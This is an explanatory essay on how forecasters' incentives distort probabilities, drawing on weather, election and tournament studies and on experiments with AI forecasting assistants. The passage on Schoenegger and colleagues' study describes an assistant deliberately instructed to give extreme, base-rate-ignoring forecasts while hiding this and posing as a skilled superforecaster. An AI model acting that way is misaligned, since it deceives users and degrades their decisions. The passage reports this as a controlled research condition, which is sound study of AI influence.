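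Vague forecasts can be made in good faith. Open Philanthropy points out that turning a hunch about the distant future into a precise question takes skill and effort, and that a forecaster may reasonably decide to share the hunch anyway. But forecasters have had little reason to make the effort. The reviewer found no sign that the people who ran or funded even the best-known long-range studies had ever checked the results.

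An AI forecasting assistant that gives a percentage avoids the confusion over words like "likely", but the question can still be too vague to score. A 70% chance that a new restaurant will "do well" is no easier to check than the 1964 forecast about reliable weather forecasts.

### Why a 20% chance of rain meant 5%

Weather forecasts are a better test, because they are numerical and can be checked against outcomes every day. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 of the American broadcaster's forecasts with rainfall in 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. The channel's website had more than 20 million users a month at the time.

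Most same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but the low ones were not. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain later that day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. On average, its same-day forecasts gave a 23% chance of rain, and it rained 18% of the time. The gap was larger in the warmer half of the year, when the average forecast was 26% and it rained 18% of the time.

Silver's explanation, which Curry quotes, is that people don't mind a sunny day after a forecast of rain, but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, told Silver that if the forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble". ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019) gives the same reason for this "wet bias". The company, whose business is checking forecasts, found that The Weather Channel and its rival AccuWeather both overstated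 the chance of rain, while the government's National Weather Service was more accurate.

A forecaster loses little by exaggerating in this way. Saying 20% when the true chance is 5.5% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.021. Viewers notice when unexpected rain ruins a picnic, but they would have to keep count to notice that it rained on only about one in eighteen of the days with a 20% forecast, instead of one in five.

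Bickel and Kim suggest a different cause, the channel's software. The channel's meteorologists edited the percentages indirectly. They changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the numbers to fit. The program counted anything up to 29% as a dry forecast, so it seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly the same. Rose also explained this system to Bickel and Kim, who don't mention angry viewers.

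Both explanations could be right. A company that heard complaints about unexpected rain, but none about unexpected dry weather, had little reason to fix a tool that overpredicted rain. But the evidence that viewers' resentment caused the bias is mainly one insider's remark, and the rain data can't show whether it did.

There is better evidence that the channel avoided forecasts of 50% to please its audience. Sharp (2012), in *tut tut tut looks like rain*, quotes a passage from Silver's book saying that The Weather Channel used to move forecasts of exactly 50% up to 60% or down to 40%, because 50% might seem "wishy-washy". This fits the records Bickel and Kim collected. Of their 16,815 forecasts for eight days ahead, 4,082 gave a 60% chance of rain and only 95 gave 50%.

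Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, confirmed the pattern with almost 13 million forecasts from three providers. They report that the channel did this on purpose because it believed users would think a 50% forecast meant the forecaster didn't know. But 50% is a strong statement where it rains on about one day in five. The table, based on the University of Texas at Austin's *What's the chance of rain?*, shows how often it rained after the channel's forecasts for the northeastern United States in the warmer months of 2008–2010.

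| Stated chance of rain | Rain followed (one day ahead) | Rain followed (eight days ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 17% |
| 20% | 11% | 26% |
| 40% | 52% | 31% |
| 60% | 73% | 36% |

The channel's next-day forecasts overstated low chances of rain and understated high ones, so it wasn't always exaggerating the chance of rain. Its forecasts for eight days ahead were much less informative than they appeared. Forecasts of 0% and 60% corresponded to actual chances of about 17% and 36%.

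The channel's audience kept growing, and by 2011 its website had more than 41 million users a month. Yet the free National Weather Service forecasts were slightly better. Bickel and colleagues compared each provider's Brier score with that of a base-rate forecaster. For next-day forecasts in the cooler months, the Weather Service's score was 47% lower and The Weather Channel's was 42% lower. In the warmer months, the figures were 36% and 33%. The two services' forecasts covered slightly different hours in much of the country, but the Weather Service also did better in the northeast, where the hours matched.

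People didn't necessarily choose badly. The Weather Channel offered forecasts for nine days, while the study could use only three from the Weather Service, and many people may have preferred its presentation. A difference this small is also hard for anyone to detect. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) examined about a year of forecasts from the Weather Service and the main media outlets in Oklahoma City and found no clear answer to which was best.

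Larger errors should be easier to notice. According to Silver's article, a study of television meteorologists in Kansas City found that when they gave a 100% chance of rain, it stayed dry a third of the time. A presenter who had said 50% on those days would have had a better Brier score.

A recent British comparison suggests that wet bias may persist, but well-calibrated forecasts could produce the same figures. Rhodes (2026), in *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps*, reports that University of Reading researchers compared forecasts from BBC Weather and the Met Office with local measurements. The apps called rain more likely than not 17% of the time, and it rained 12% of the time. If an app gave a 60% chance of rain 17% of the time and a 2% chance the rest of the time, and both numbers were accurate, it would rain about 12% of the time. To show bias, the researchers would need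 to report how often it rained after each stated percentage, as Bickel and Kim did.

### Election modellers and the pressure to be careful

*Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) explains that election modellers face pressure towards both overconfidence and underconfidence. Most readers just want to know who will win, which rewards a forecaster who tells them. Gelman and colleagues compare this to the position of a car mechanic, who gets paid for a confident diagnosis even if it is wrong but may lose the customer to a less honest rival by admitting to being unsure.

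The penalty for a bold mistake can be small. Before the 2016 election, the neuroscientist Sam Wang gave Hillary Clinton a 98% chance of winning, while the cartoonist Scott Adams gave Donald Trump a 98% chance of winning in a landslide. Trump won, but with a minority of the votes. Wang was soon explaining the polls in *The New York Times*, and Adams announced that he had reached 100,000 Twitter followers.

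A third forecast, from the *Huffington Post* model run by Natalie Jackson, also gave Clinton a 98% chance on election day, but for a different reason. Jackson later explained the error in an article for the Center for Politics. She had resisted adding sources of error that seemed subjective, so the model's uncertainty depended mainly on how many days were left. Clinton's probability started at 84% in early October and rose as the election approached, even when some polls showed the race getting closer.

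Moving from 84% to 98% improves the Brier score by 0.025 if Clinton wins and worsens it by 0.255 if she loses, so it improves the expected score only if Clinton's true chance was above 91%. Jackson blames her methods rather than any wish to please readers, and she had little reason to make excuses, since the article argues that selling such forecasts to the public is "at best a disservice". An extreme forecast therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster was trying to please an audience.

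Other modellers had reasons to be too cautious. Gelman and colleagues report that political candidates given a 20% chance by FiveThirtyEight won about 14% of the time, and those given an 80% chance won about 88% of the time. Its sports forecasts were well calibrated. Gelman and colleagues suggest that sports bettors are used to probabilities, whereas the public treats a political favourite's defeat as the forecaster's failure, so political forecasters are safer keeping their probabilities closer to 50%. Some news editors also didn't want to "call the race" early, whatever their models showed.

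This evidence has weaknesses. FiveThirtyEight's record covers only a few election years, and Gelman and one of his co-authors worked on *The Economist*'s rival forecast. But Gelman admits to feeling the same fear. He built an election model in 1992 and didn't do so again in the following elections, partly because one unlucky result could have made him look foolish.

Editors also want news, which a good forecast rarely provides. Gelman and colleagues show that a change of one percentage point in Joe Biden's chance of winning in 2020 corresponded to a change of about a tenth of a point in his expected share of the vote, which is too small for any poll to measure. A site that reports such changes every day is reporting noise, but it would struggle to keep readers if it reported every day that nothing had changed.

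The cautious and bold forecasts looked further apart to readers than they were. In 2020, *The Economist* gave Biden an 87% chance of winning and FiveThirtyEight gave him 71%. But *The Economist* expected him to get 54% of the two-party vote, give or take 2 points, and FiveThirtyEight expected 53%, give or take 3. Gelman and colleagues say there is no easy way to choose between those estimates.

### Standing out or staying safe

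The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen have modelled when forecasters exaggerate and when they herd (stay close to what everyone else predicts). As Gelman and colleagues summarise the theory, forecasters have both public and private information, and how they use the private information depends on how they are rewarded.

Suppose the consensus forecast for inflation is 3%, and one economist has private evidence that points to 5%. If the two deserve equal weight, the honest forecast is 4%. In the first model, the economist wants a reputation for having good private evidence. Clients who expect honesty will infer from a forecast of 4% that the evidence pointed to 5%. But the economist expects inflation of about 4%, so that evidence will probably look too high once inflation is known. If the economist announces 3.5% instead, clients will infer that the evidence pointed to 4%, which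 is more likely to look accurate.

So the economist moves the forecast towards the consensus. Clients who understand this will stop taking the forecast literally, which gives the economist a reason to adjust it again. Eventually, the economist can credibly tell them only whether the private evidence is above or below the consensus, not by how much.

In the second model, forecasters compete in a contest that rewards only the most accurate one, and the economist gains by exaggerating. Moving the honest forecast slightly further from the consensus barely reduces the chance of being right, because the economist thinks nearby values are almost as likely, but it leaves fewer rivals close by. Suppose the economist's uncertainty about inflation and the spread of rival forecasts both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one point. Going from 4% to 4.25% makes an exact hit about 3% less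 likely, while the number of rivals nearby falls by about 25%.

The models help explain why forecasters with the same public can arrive at both FiveThirtyEight's caution and Adams's 98%. Under the models, a well-known forecaster with a reputation to lose would stay close to other forecasts, while an outsider who needs one spectacular success would exaggerate. The AI developer who gambles to reach the top of a leaderboard is in the outsider's position.

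The theory works best where outcomes are frequent, as in finance or sport. Gelman and colleagues warn that it predicts much less about elections, because readers can't tell how good the forecasters are and may judge them by their politics or personality. They suspect that this makes exaggeration even more tempting. After Trump won, Adams got credit for naming the winner and lost little of it for wrongly predicting a landslide.

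### Who wanted these forecasts

Neither theory requires the audience to be foolish, and the records don't show that it was. Producers and editors chose Tetlock's hedgehogs based on what they thought viewers would watch, and owners decided which producers to keep. Measuring what the audience wanted would require comparing viewing figures before and after an outlet made its forecasts more honest, and these records contain no such comparison.

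The historical records show what forecasters believed about their audiences, and some of those beliefs were probably wrong. In April 1997, the National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold back 52 feet. According to Silver's article, the service's past errors implied about a 35% chance that the water would go over the levees. Although the Weather Service had no advertisers to please, its forecasters stressed the 49 feet and left out the uncertainty. They later told researchers they had feared that the public would lose confidence in the forecast. The river reached 54 feet, and the flood damaged or destroyed more than three-quarters of the city's homes. In Joslyn's later experiments, people who saw probabilities trusted forecasts more, so the forecasters' fear was probably mistaken.

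The Weather Channel's belief about 50% has better support, since people in laboratory experiments also preferred more extreme probabilities. Its guess that viewers forgive unnecessary warnings of rain is plausible too. *That's not what my app says* describes a survey in which a significant majority didn't consider a rain forecast inaccurate if they stayed dry but it rained nearby. But this may just be a fair reading of a forecast for a whole area, and it doesn't show how people react to rain that nobody forecast.

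Visitor attractions also put pressure on forecasters. Rhodes notes that Chester Zoo and other British attractions have complained about apps that sum up a mostly dry day with a single rain cloud. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Should Venues Push Back on "Misleading" Weather Forecasts?*, reports that attractions believe the Met Office's simple icons cost them hundreds of thousands of pounds a year. The attractions want fewer warnings of rain, while a broadcaster worried about ruined picnics has reason to give more.

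A forecaster usually learns what the audience wants only slowly and indirectly, through all these people, while an AI company that trains a model on users' ratings learns directly what users thought of each answer.

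## Tournament data: do readers' ratings of explanations track accuracy

Training an AI on users' ratings will improve its forecasts only if users tend to give more accurate answers higher ratings. Researchers can test this directly with data from forecasting tournaments in which people wrote a rationale for each forecast, other people rated the rationales, and the organisers later scored the forecasts. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, analysed two large sets of such ratings. High ratings were a very weak indicator of a forecast's accuracy in the first set and a stronger one in the second.

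### The forecasts and the crowd

The first dataset comes from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a tournament for forecasting world events. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored it from 2011 to 2015. Karvetski and colleagues used the data from the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They kept each forecaster's first rationale on each yes/no question and dropped any shorter than ten words, which left 55,463 forecasts with rationales.

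Most of the rationales were short, with a median of 35 words. In December 2013, for example, one forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before the new year. The forecaster reasoned that time was running out, that the United States still wanted to discuss nuclear weapons, and that Kim had shown no willingness to discuss them.

Some questions are much easier than others, so Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecast with the crowd's. They defined the crowd's forecast as the median of the 11 most recent forecasts by different people, and subtracted the forecaster's Brier score from the crowd's. Suppose the crowd says 30% and a forecaster says 10%. If the event doesn't happen, the crowd scores 0.09 and the forecaster 0.01, so the forecaster is ahead by 0.08. If it does happen, the forecaster is behind by 0.32. In the tournament, 43% of forecasts beat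 the crowd, 48% did worse and the rest tied.

A second measure averages, over a forecaster's whole season, how well they did on each question compared with everyone else who answered it. It also rewards updating forecasts as news comes in, while the first measure scores a single forecast.

### Sixty reasoning patterns

Raters could not be blamed for giving accurate forecasts low ratings if rationales contained no clues to accuracy. To find out how much readers could learn from a rationale, Karvetski and colleagues listed sixty reasoning patterns, mostly from research on judgment and forecasting. They expected some to go with accuracy, such as using base rates or considering how much time was left, and others to go with inaccuracy, such as relying on gut feeling or oversimplifying.

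The language model GPT-4o read each rationale, along with the question and the forecast, and scored every pattern from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). A statistical procedure then assigned each pattern a weight and combined the scores into one composite. Karvetski and colleagues set the weights using some of the questions and tested them on the others.

The composite had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The composite was mainly useful for spotting bad forecasts. When the researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score, the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 on average, and the third-lowest by only 0.04. Among the six highest groups, accuracy improved little as the score rose.

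The composite is a useful benchmark, but it isn't a pure measure of good reasoning. In a test on 500 rationales, GPT-4o found a clear mismatch between the rationale and the forecast in 497 when it scored the patterns one at a time, but not when it scored them all together.

A rationale can also improve without the forecast improving. The tournament's organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability. Among 413 forecasters who were new to their season, the trained ones wrote longer rationales (an average of 42.5 words, against 29) and used more facts and statistical reasoning. But their accuracy over the season was almost identical to the untrained group's, so a reader judging by the rationales would have wrongly expected the trained group to be more accurate. The sample was small, however, and an earlier analysis of the tournament did find a benefit from training.

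### What the tournament's raters rewarded

In the tournament's final season, the organisers showed selected rationales as "tips" to forecasters on a parallel platform, who had already made their own forecasts on the same questions. They saw each rationale without the probability and rated its usefulness from 1 to 5, using a checklist from the project's training materials. The checklist covered habits such as comparing the event with similar past cases and considering other people's views. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales, each of which had at least three ratings.

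A rationale's average rating correlated only 0.07 with the accuracy of its forecast. The composite correlated 0.23 with accuracy on the same rationales. The ratings helped a little in identifying the worst forecasts, but within the middle third of rationales and within the top third, higher ratings did not go with better accuracy.

This comparison favours the composite because GPT-4o was given the forecast probability and the raters weren't. One of the composite's best signs of accuracy was whether the rationale matched the forecast, which the raters couldn't check.

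But the raters also misjudged features they could see, and length is the best example. Ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of a rationale's word count. (On this scale, going from 25 words to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 225.) Yet length was essentially unrelated to the accuracy of the forecast, with a correlation of −0.03 in this sample.

The raters recognised many good and bad signs. They liked concrete reasoning and attention to timing, which tended to accompany accurate forecasts, and disliked vague generalities and gut feeling, which tended to accompany inaccurate ones. Their main problem was misjudging how much each sign mattered. Apart from length, they cared most about whether a rationale consisted mainly of checkable facts. This was a good sign on its own, but it added little information about accuracy once the researchers accounted for the other patterns.

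When all the patterns and length were considered together, extreme confidence was the strongest negative sign of accuracy. Rationales showed extreme confidence if they said an event "will" or "will not" happen, or that the outcome was nearly certain. Raters gave this almost no weight, whereas the students in Price and Stone's experiments had rewarded overconfidence. But describing an outcome as inevitable or impossible counted slightly in a forecast's favour in the main composite, perhaps because forecasters sometimes had good grounds for such strong language.

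The raters also often disagreed with one another. Among pairs who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales, the average correlation between their ratings was 0.33. When ratings are grouped into "above 3" and "3 or below", two raters agreed 69% of the time, partly by chance. These were experienced forecasters with a shared checklist, so ordinary users would probably agree even less about what makes a good explanation.

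### A second study with better results

The second set of ratings comes from *Team Dynamics*, a later experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants forecast quantities instead of yes/no events. For each quantity, they gave the values they thought it had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Karvetski and colleagues ranked the forecasts on each question by accuracy. The questions resolved in the summer of 2025, long after GPT-4o's training cutoff, so its training data couldn't have included the answers.

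Participants later rated other people's rationales from 1 to 5 by how much they helped them update their own forecasts. Across 42,809 rationales, the average rating had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy, compared with 0.16 for the composite. Better-rated forecasts tended to be more accurate across the whole range of ratings, even within the top third, whereas the composite was again useful mainly at the low end.

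The two studies differed in several ways that could explain the improvement. People may judge more carefully when they are looking for help with their own forecast than when they are applying a checklist. Rationales about quantities may also give more information, such as the latest figure and its recent trend. The composite was also at a disadvantage, because its weights came from yes/no questions in the earlier tournament. Karvetski and colleagues preregistered their plan for testing the composite, but both comparisons with human ratings were exploratory, so neither deserves much more trust than the other.

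In the second study, readers again tended to rate longer explanations as more helpful. Helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the square root of the word count, higher than with any of the sixty patterns. A formula fitted to the tournament's ratings also predicted the new ones well, with a correlation of 0.54. The two groups of raters therefore had similar tastes, but their ratings tracked accuracy better in one study than in the other.

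### Choosing between two forecasts

Suppose a reader takes two forecasts at random and trusts the one with the higher-rated rationale. If ratings and accuracy both roughly follow bell curves, the chance of picking the more accurate forecast is ½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π, where *r* is the correlation between ratings and accuracy. Chance alone would give 50%. The table applies this formula to the results of Karvetski and colleagues. The percentages are approximate because real Brier scores don't follow a bell curve.

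| Choice | Using readers' ratings | Using the composite |
|---|---|---|
| Two forecasts, ACE | 52% (*r* = 0.07) | 57% (*r* = 0.23) |
| Two forecasts, Team Dynamics | 56% (*r* = 0.19) | 55% (*r* = 0.16) |
| Two forecasters, ACE | 63% (*r* = 0.40) | 67% (*r* = 0.50) |
| Two forecasters, Team Dynamics | 61% (*r* = 0.33) | 65% (*r* = 0.46) |

By the same formula, someone who always chose the longer of two ACE rationales would pick the raters' favorite about 71% of the time, but the more accurate forecast only about 49% of the time.

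The percentages for single forecasts are low partly because of luck. On a single event, the overconfident forecaster B usually outscores forecaster A, so even a perfect judge of forecasts would often seem to have chosen badly. Luck also limits how well past accuracy predicts single forecasts. In the ACE data, forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, but at only 0.13 with the accuracy of their single forecasts. Compared with 0.13, a correlation of 0.19 is respectable, but 0.07 is still poor.

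Ratings tracked accuracy better when Karvetski and colleagues averaged them for each forecaster, partly because luck matters less over many forecasts. These averages covered at least ten rationales with at least three ratings each. Forecasters who usually wrote longer rationales were also somewhat more accurate over a season (a correlation of 0.24), even though a longer individual rationale did not indicate a better forecast. These forecasters may have put in more effort, including by updating their forecasts more often.

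A user who asks an AI one question would judge the forecast's accuracy less well than the table suggests. The ACE ratings averaged about 11 people's opinions per rationale, which removes some of the disagreement between raters. If two people's ratings typically had a correlation of 0.33, one person's ratings would have a correlation of only about 0.04 with accuracy. That person would pick the better of two forecasts about 51% of the time.

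### From tournament raters to ordinary users

The raters in both studies were forecasters themselves. The ACE raters also knew the questions well and had a checklist, so members of the public might do worse. But an AI's users normally see the probability beside the rationale, which the ACE raters did not. This lets users notice when a rationale full of doubts ends in a forecast of 97%.

People wrote all the rationales, often in a sentence or two. Some of the clearest warning signs were careless habits, such as citing no evidence and going with a feeling. AI systems seldom write like that, even when their forecasts are poor. If good and bad AI forecasts both come with orderly, factual explanations, readers' ratings may be much less informative about accuracy than they were in the tournament. Length also showed at least some effort when people wrote the rationales, but an AI can easily make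 an answer longer.

### Why added detail persuades

Long rationales may appeal to readers partly because detail makes a story easier to believe. Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) showed that adding detail to an event can make it seem more likely, even though the extra detail can't raise its probability. This error, called the conjunction fallacy, breaks the rule that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. For example, rain and a late train can't be more likely than rain, because it rains every time both happen.

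In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The average for the more detailed scenario was more than three times as high, although a suspension could also have happened in many other ways.

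Students made the same mistake about floods, giving a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that a cause and its effect make a better story than the effect alone, and people partly judge likelihood by how well the story fits together. They warned that a political analyst can make a scenario more convincing by adding plausible causes and consequences, even though each addition can only lower its probability.

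Detail about the future makes a forecast less likely to come true, because every added step has to happen. If a rationale describes five steps towards the sale of a company, and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole sequence has only a 33% chance. Facts that are already known, such as a company's debts or last month's inflation, don't have this effect. Karvetski and colleagues didn't test whether their raters confused these two kinds of detail, so the conjunction fallacy is only a possible reason why longer rationales appealed to them.

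### The dispute over wording

Much of the later debate concerned another of Tversky and Kahneman's examples. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been concerned about discrimination as a student. Of the 142 students they asked, 85% said "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" was more probable than "Linda is a bank teller".

In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most such "errors" don't violate probability theory. One version of this objection is that "probable" can mean "plausible" or "believable" in everyday speech. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich and asked them to explain the word to someone with limited German. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases had a mathematical meaning. Of the 15 students who broke the conjunction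 rule, 12 gave no mathematical paraphrase. If the question is which description is more believable given what we know about Linda, choosing the feminist bank teller is reasonable.

Tversky and Kahneman had partly answered this in their original paper. When they asked students which statement they would bet on for a chance to win $10, the share who broke the rule fell, but only to 56%. In another test, which used neither "probable" nor "and", students bet on sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, yet 65% of those playing for real money bet on it.

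"And" is also ambiguous. An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes friends who aren't colleagues, so some people might read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group. The two sides tested this together in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), with Mellers as arbiter. Different groups of participants estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description. The table shows their average answers, with "and are" as the clearer wording.

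| Other items to judge | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and" feminists | Bank tellers "and are" feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Five, which people ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The clearer wording removed the effect only when people had nothing else to judge about Linda. In the first experiment, people also gave a higher number for "feminist bank tellers", which has no "and", than for bank tellers. A similar story about a man called James produced the effect in the third experiment but not in the first.

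*The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and* (Hertwig, Benz and Krauss, 2008) developed the objection that "and" is ambiguous, and *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again* (Tentori and Crupi, 2011) disputed it. More recently, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues) repeated the joint experiment with 1,032 people. It found the effect for Linda but not for James, and no support for the idea that the ambiguity of "and" was responsible. Wording matters, but it probably doesn't explain the whole effect, which also depends on the story.

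Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce this mistake. In a question about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman asked "how many of the 100 participants" instead, only 25% made the mistake. But these students saw both descriptions together. Mellers and colleagues gave each person only one of the Linda descriptions, and the effect often remained even with counts. Someone reading a forecast also usually sees a detailed scenario without a plain version beside it.

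Another defence of the Istanbul forecasters is that reading about Poland may have alerted the second group to a real danger that the first group hadn't considered. If so, the second group would also have given a higher chance to a suspension for any reason, and the first group's mistake was overlooking that danger. A scenario in an AI's rationale can likewise help a user by describing a way the outcome could happen that the user hadn't thought of.

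*Burdensome Details*, an essay on the experiment, argues that forecasters should treat the word "and" as a warning and lower the probability substantially. A user can also check the AI's consistency by asking how likely the outcome is, however it comes about. That probability should be at least as high as the probability of the particular scenario.

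## Experiments with people who take forecasts from AI

The tournament raters judged explanations written by people. Researchers have also run a few experiments on how people use AI forecasts, and many more on how people judge AI answers to factual questions. The experiments on factual questions are only a partial guide to how people use forecasts, because someone who doubts a factual answer can look it up, which isn't possible for a forecast that a company will be sold next year.

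### An assistant designed to give bad advice

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked people to forecast six numbers for the end of December, such as the dollar's value in roubles and how many migrants would reach Europe by sea that month. Their analysis covers 991 people, each of whom had one of three chatbots to help:

- The careful assistant was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to act like a superforecaster. It was to start from base rates, weigh the evidence on both sides and often give a range.
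- The flawed assistant was the same model with instructions to ignore base rates, take extreme positions and admit no uncertainty. It was also to hide all this and pose as a superforecaster with a good track record.
- The control assistant was an older, weaker model with instructions not to give forecasts.

Participants had to send their chatbot at least one message, but could then use it as much or as little as they liked. The table shows their errors, scaled so the six questions are comparable.

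| Assistant | Average error | Average error without the Bitcoin question | Error of the group's median without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Flawed | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

Across all six questions, the careful assistant's users had 24% less error than the control group, and the flawed assistant's users had 28% less. The difference between the two groups of users was not statistically significant, even though the flawed assistant's own forecasts were much worse than the careful assistant's. When the researchers asked it the questions directly, the flawed assistant overestimated the number of migrants by 471% and the number of new AI papers by 322%. The careful assistant was off by 20% and 55%, and was closer on all six questions.

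The two groups looked equally accurate largely because of one question, about Bitcoin's "hash rate", the computing power of the network. The correct number was in the hundreds of millions, but many participants gave far smaller numbers, and some may have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars. The flawed assistant's users gave a median answer about 100,000 times higher than the others did, so the assistant's exaggeration brought them closer to the correct number. When this question is excluded, the careful assistant reduced error by 41% and the flawed one by 29%, a significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to drop the question only after seeing the results, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the original one.

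The flawed assistant's group still beat the control group, probably because the assistant saved people from wild guesses. Another question asked how many commercial flights would be in operation worldwide on 31 December. Someone with no idea might guess a thousand or ten million, and would be much closer if they copied the flawed assistant's answer, which was 46% too high. The medians in the last column of the table support this explanation. A few wild guesses hardly affect a median, and by that measure the flawed assistant's group did worse than the control group. The assistant seems to have helped the people who would have been furthest off while misleading many of the others.

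The experiment measured how accurate people's forecasts were, not whether they could judge the assistant. Schoenegger and colleagues don't compare how much participants trusted the two assistants or how closely they followed them. The results for individual questions are also inconclusive. On the rouble question, the flawed assistant's users had more error than the control group (0.78 against 0.67), so at least some of them probably followed bad advice. On the migrant question, they did about as well as the control group, possibly because many of them noticed an absurd number and ignored it.

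The flawed assistant had almost exactly the same effect on participants with above-average forecasting skill as on the rest, although the skill test covered only three events.

The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that either assistant was better than none. The models are also three years old and had no access to the internet. A current system with access to news would rarely overestimate anything by 471%. It is more likely to give a probability of 90% when it should give 70%, which is much harder for a user to notice.

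### Whether people improve on the AI

Someone who could tell good AI forecasts from bad ones should do better than the AI alone, because they would keep the good ones and change the bad ones, as long as they also knew which way to change the number. Comparing people who have an AI with the AI on its own therefore indirectly tests this ability, which Schoenegger and colleagues didn't measure.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small pilot with students and other adults in Berkeley, California. Participants worked in teams of three but each gave their own forecasts on live Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Some teams had no AI, while others had one of four models, ranging from a small open model to Gemini 3 Pro. Ming then sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had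 used it.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket's prices | – | 0.035 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 0.055 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |

The 42 people who had an AI scored about 0.136 on average, barely better than the people without one and far worse than the AI alone. Most of these AI users would have done better to submit the model's forecast unchanged.

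The people who used the AI to check a guess did worst, and would have done better by answering 50% every time. The AI was a good forecaster, so checking would have helped if they had moved their guesses towards its number when the two differed. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to support their own reasoning rather than to challenge it. The scores can't show whether they overruled good forecasts or asked leading questions and got answers that agreed with them.

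The nine people who argued with the model were the only group to beat it. They scored higher than other AI users on curiosity, intellectual humility and the habit of seeing things from other people's point of view. Intelligence test scores predicted accuracy among people without AI but not among people with it.

These groups are too small to support firm conclusions. Teammates answered the same ten questions, so nine people could come from as few as three teams, and a few surprising outcomes could move a whole group's score. Ming also sorted people by what they did instead of assigning them a way of working, so telling everyone to argue with the AI might not help. The score of the people who "adopted" the AI's answers is hard to explain, because even the weakest model scored 0.071 alone. They must often have changed the answers or received different ones in conversation.

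Ming also gave 30 other people an assistant that asked questions and refused to give answers. Of these, 30% reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% in the main study, and they were about as accurate as the people who did so in the main study. But participants of every kind rated their satisfaction at only about 1 or 2 out of 10.

Other recent studies found mixed results when people worked with AI. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which AI models, managers and investors predicted how live projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would do. Teams that combined people with AI did not beat the best model alone. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) used prediction markets to forecast whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. Markets that mixed people and AI had the lowest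 error in sociology and political science, but people trading without AI did best in psychology. People may add more where they know something the model doesn't, but these results come from very few outcomes.

### Asking a second AI

A user who doubts one AI's forecast can easily ask another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested how much this helps by giving 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like "a single oracle with noise".

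That correlation exaggerates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so chance in the outcome shifts every forecaster's error by the same amount. If forecaster A always says 70% and forecaster B always says 90%, their errors always differ by 20 points and so have a correlation of 1, even if only B is overconfident.

A simpler and more convincing result is that all three models gave probabilities that were too high on average, by between 7 and 14 percentage points. A user who got an overestimate from one model and asked another for a second opinion would often have got another overestimate. These models are now old, and current ones may overestimate less, but companies still train their models on much of the same text. Agreement between two chatbots is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

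### Distrust of AI forecasts

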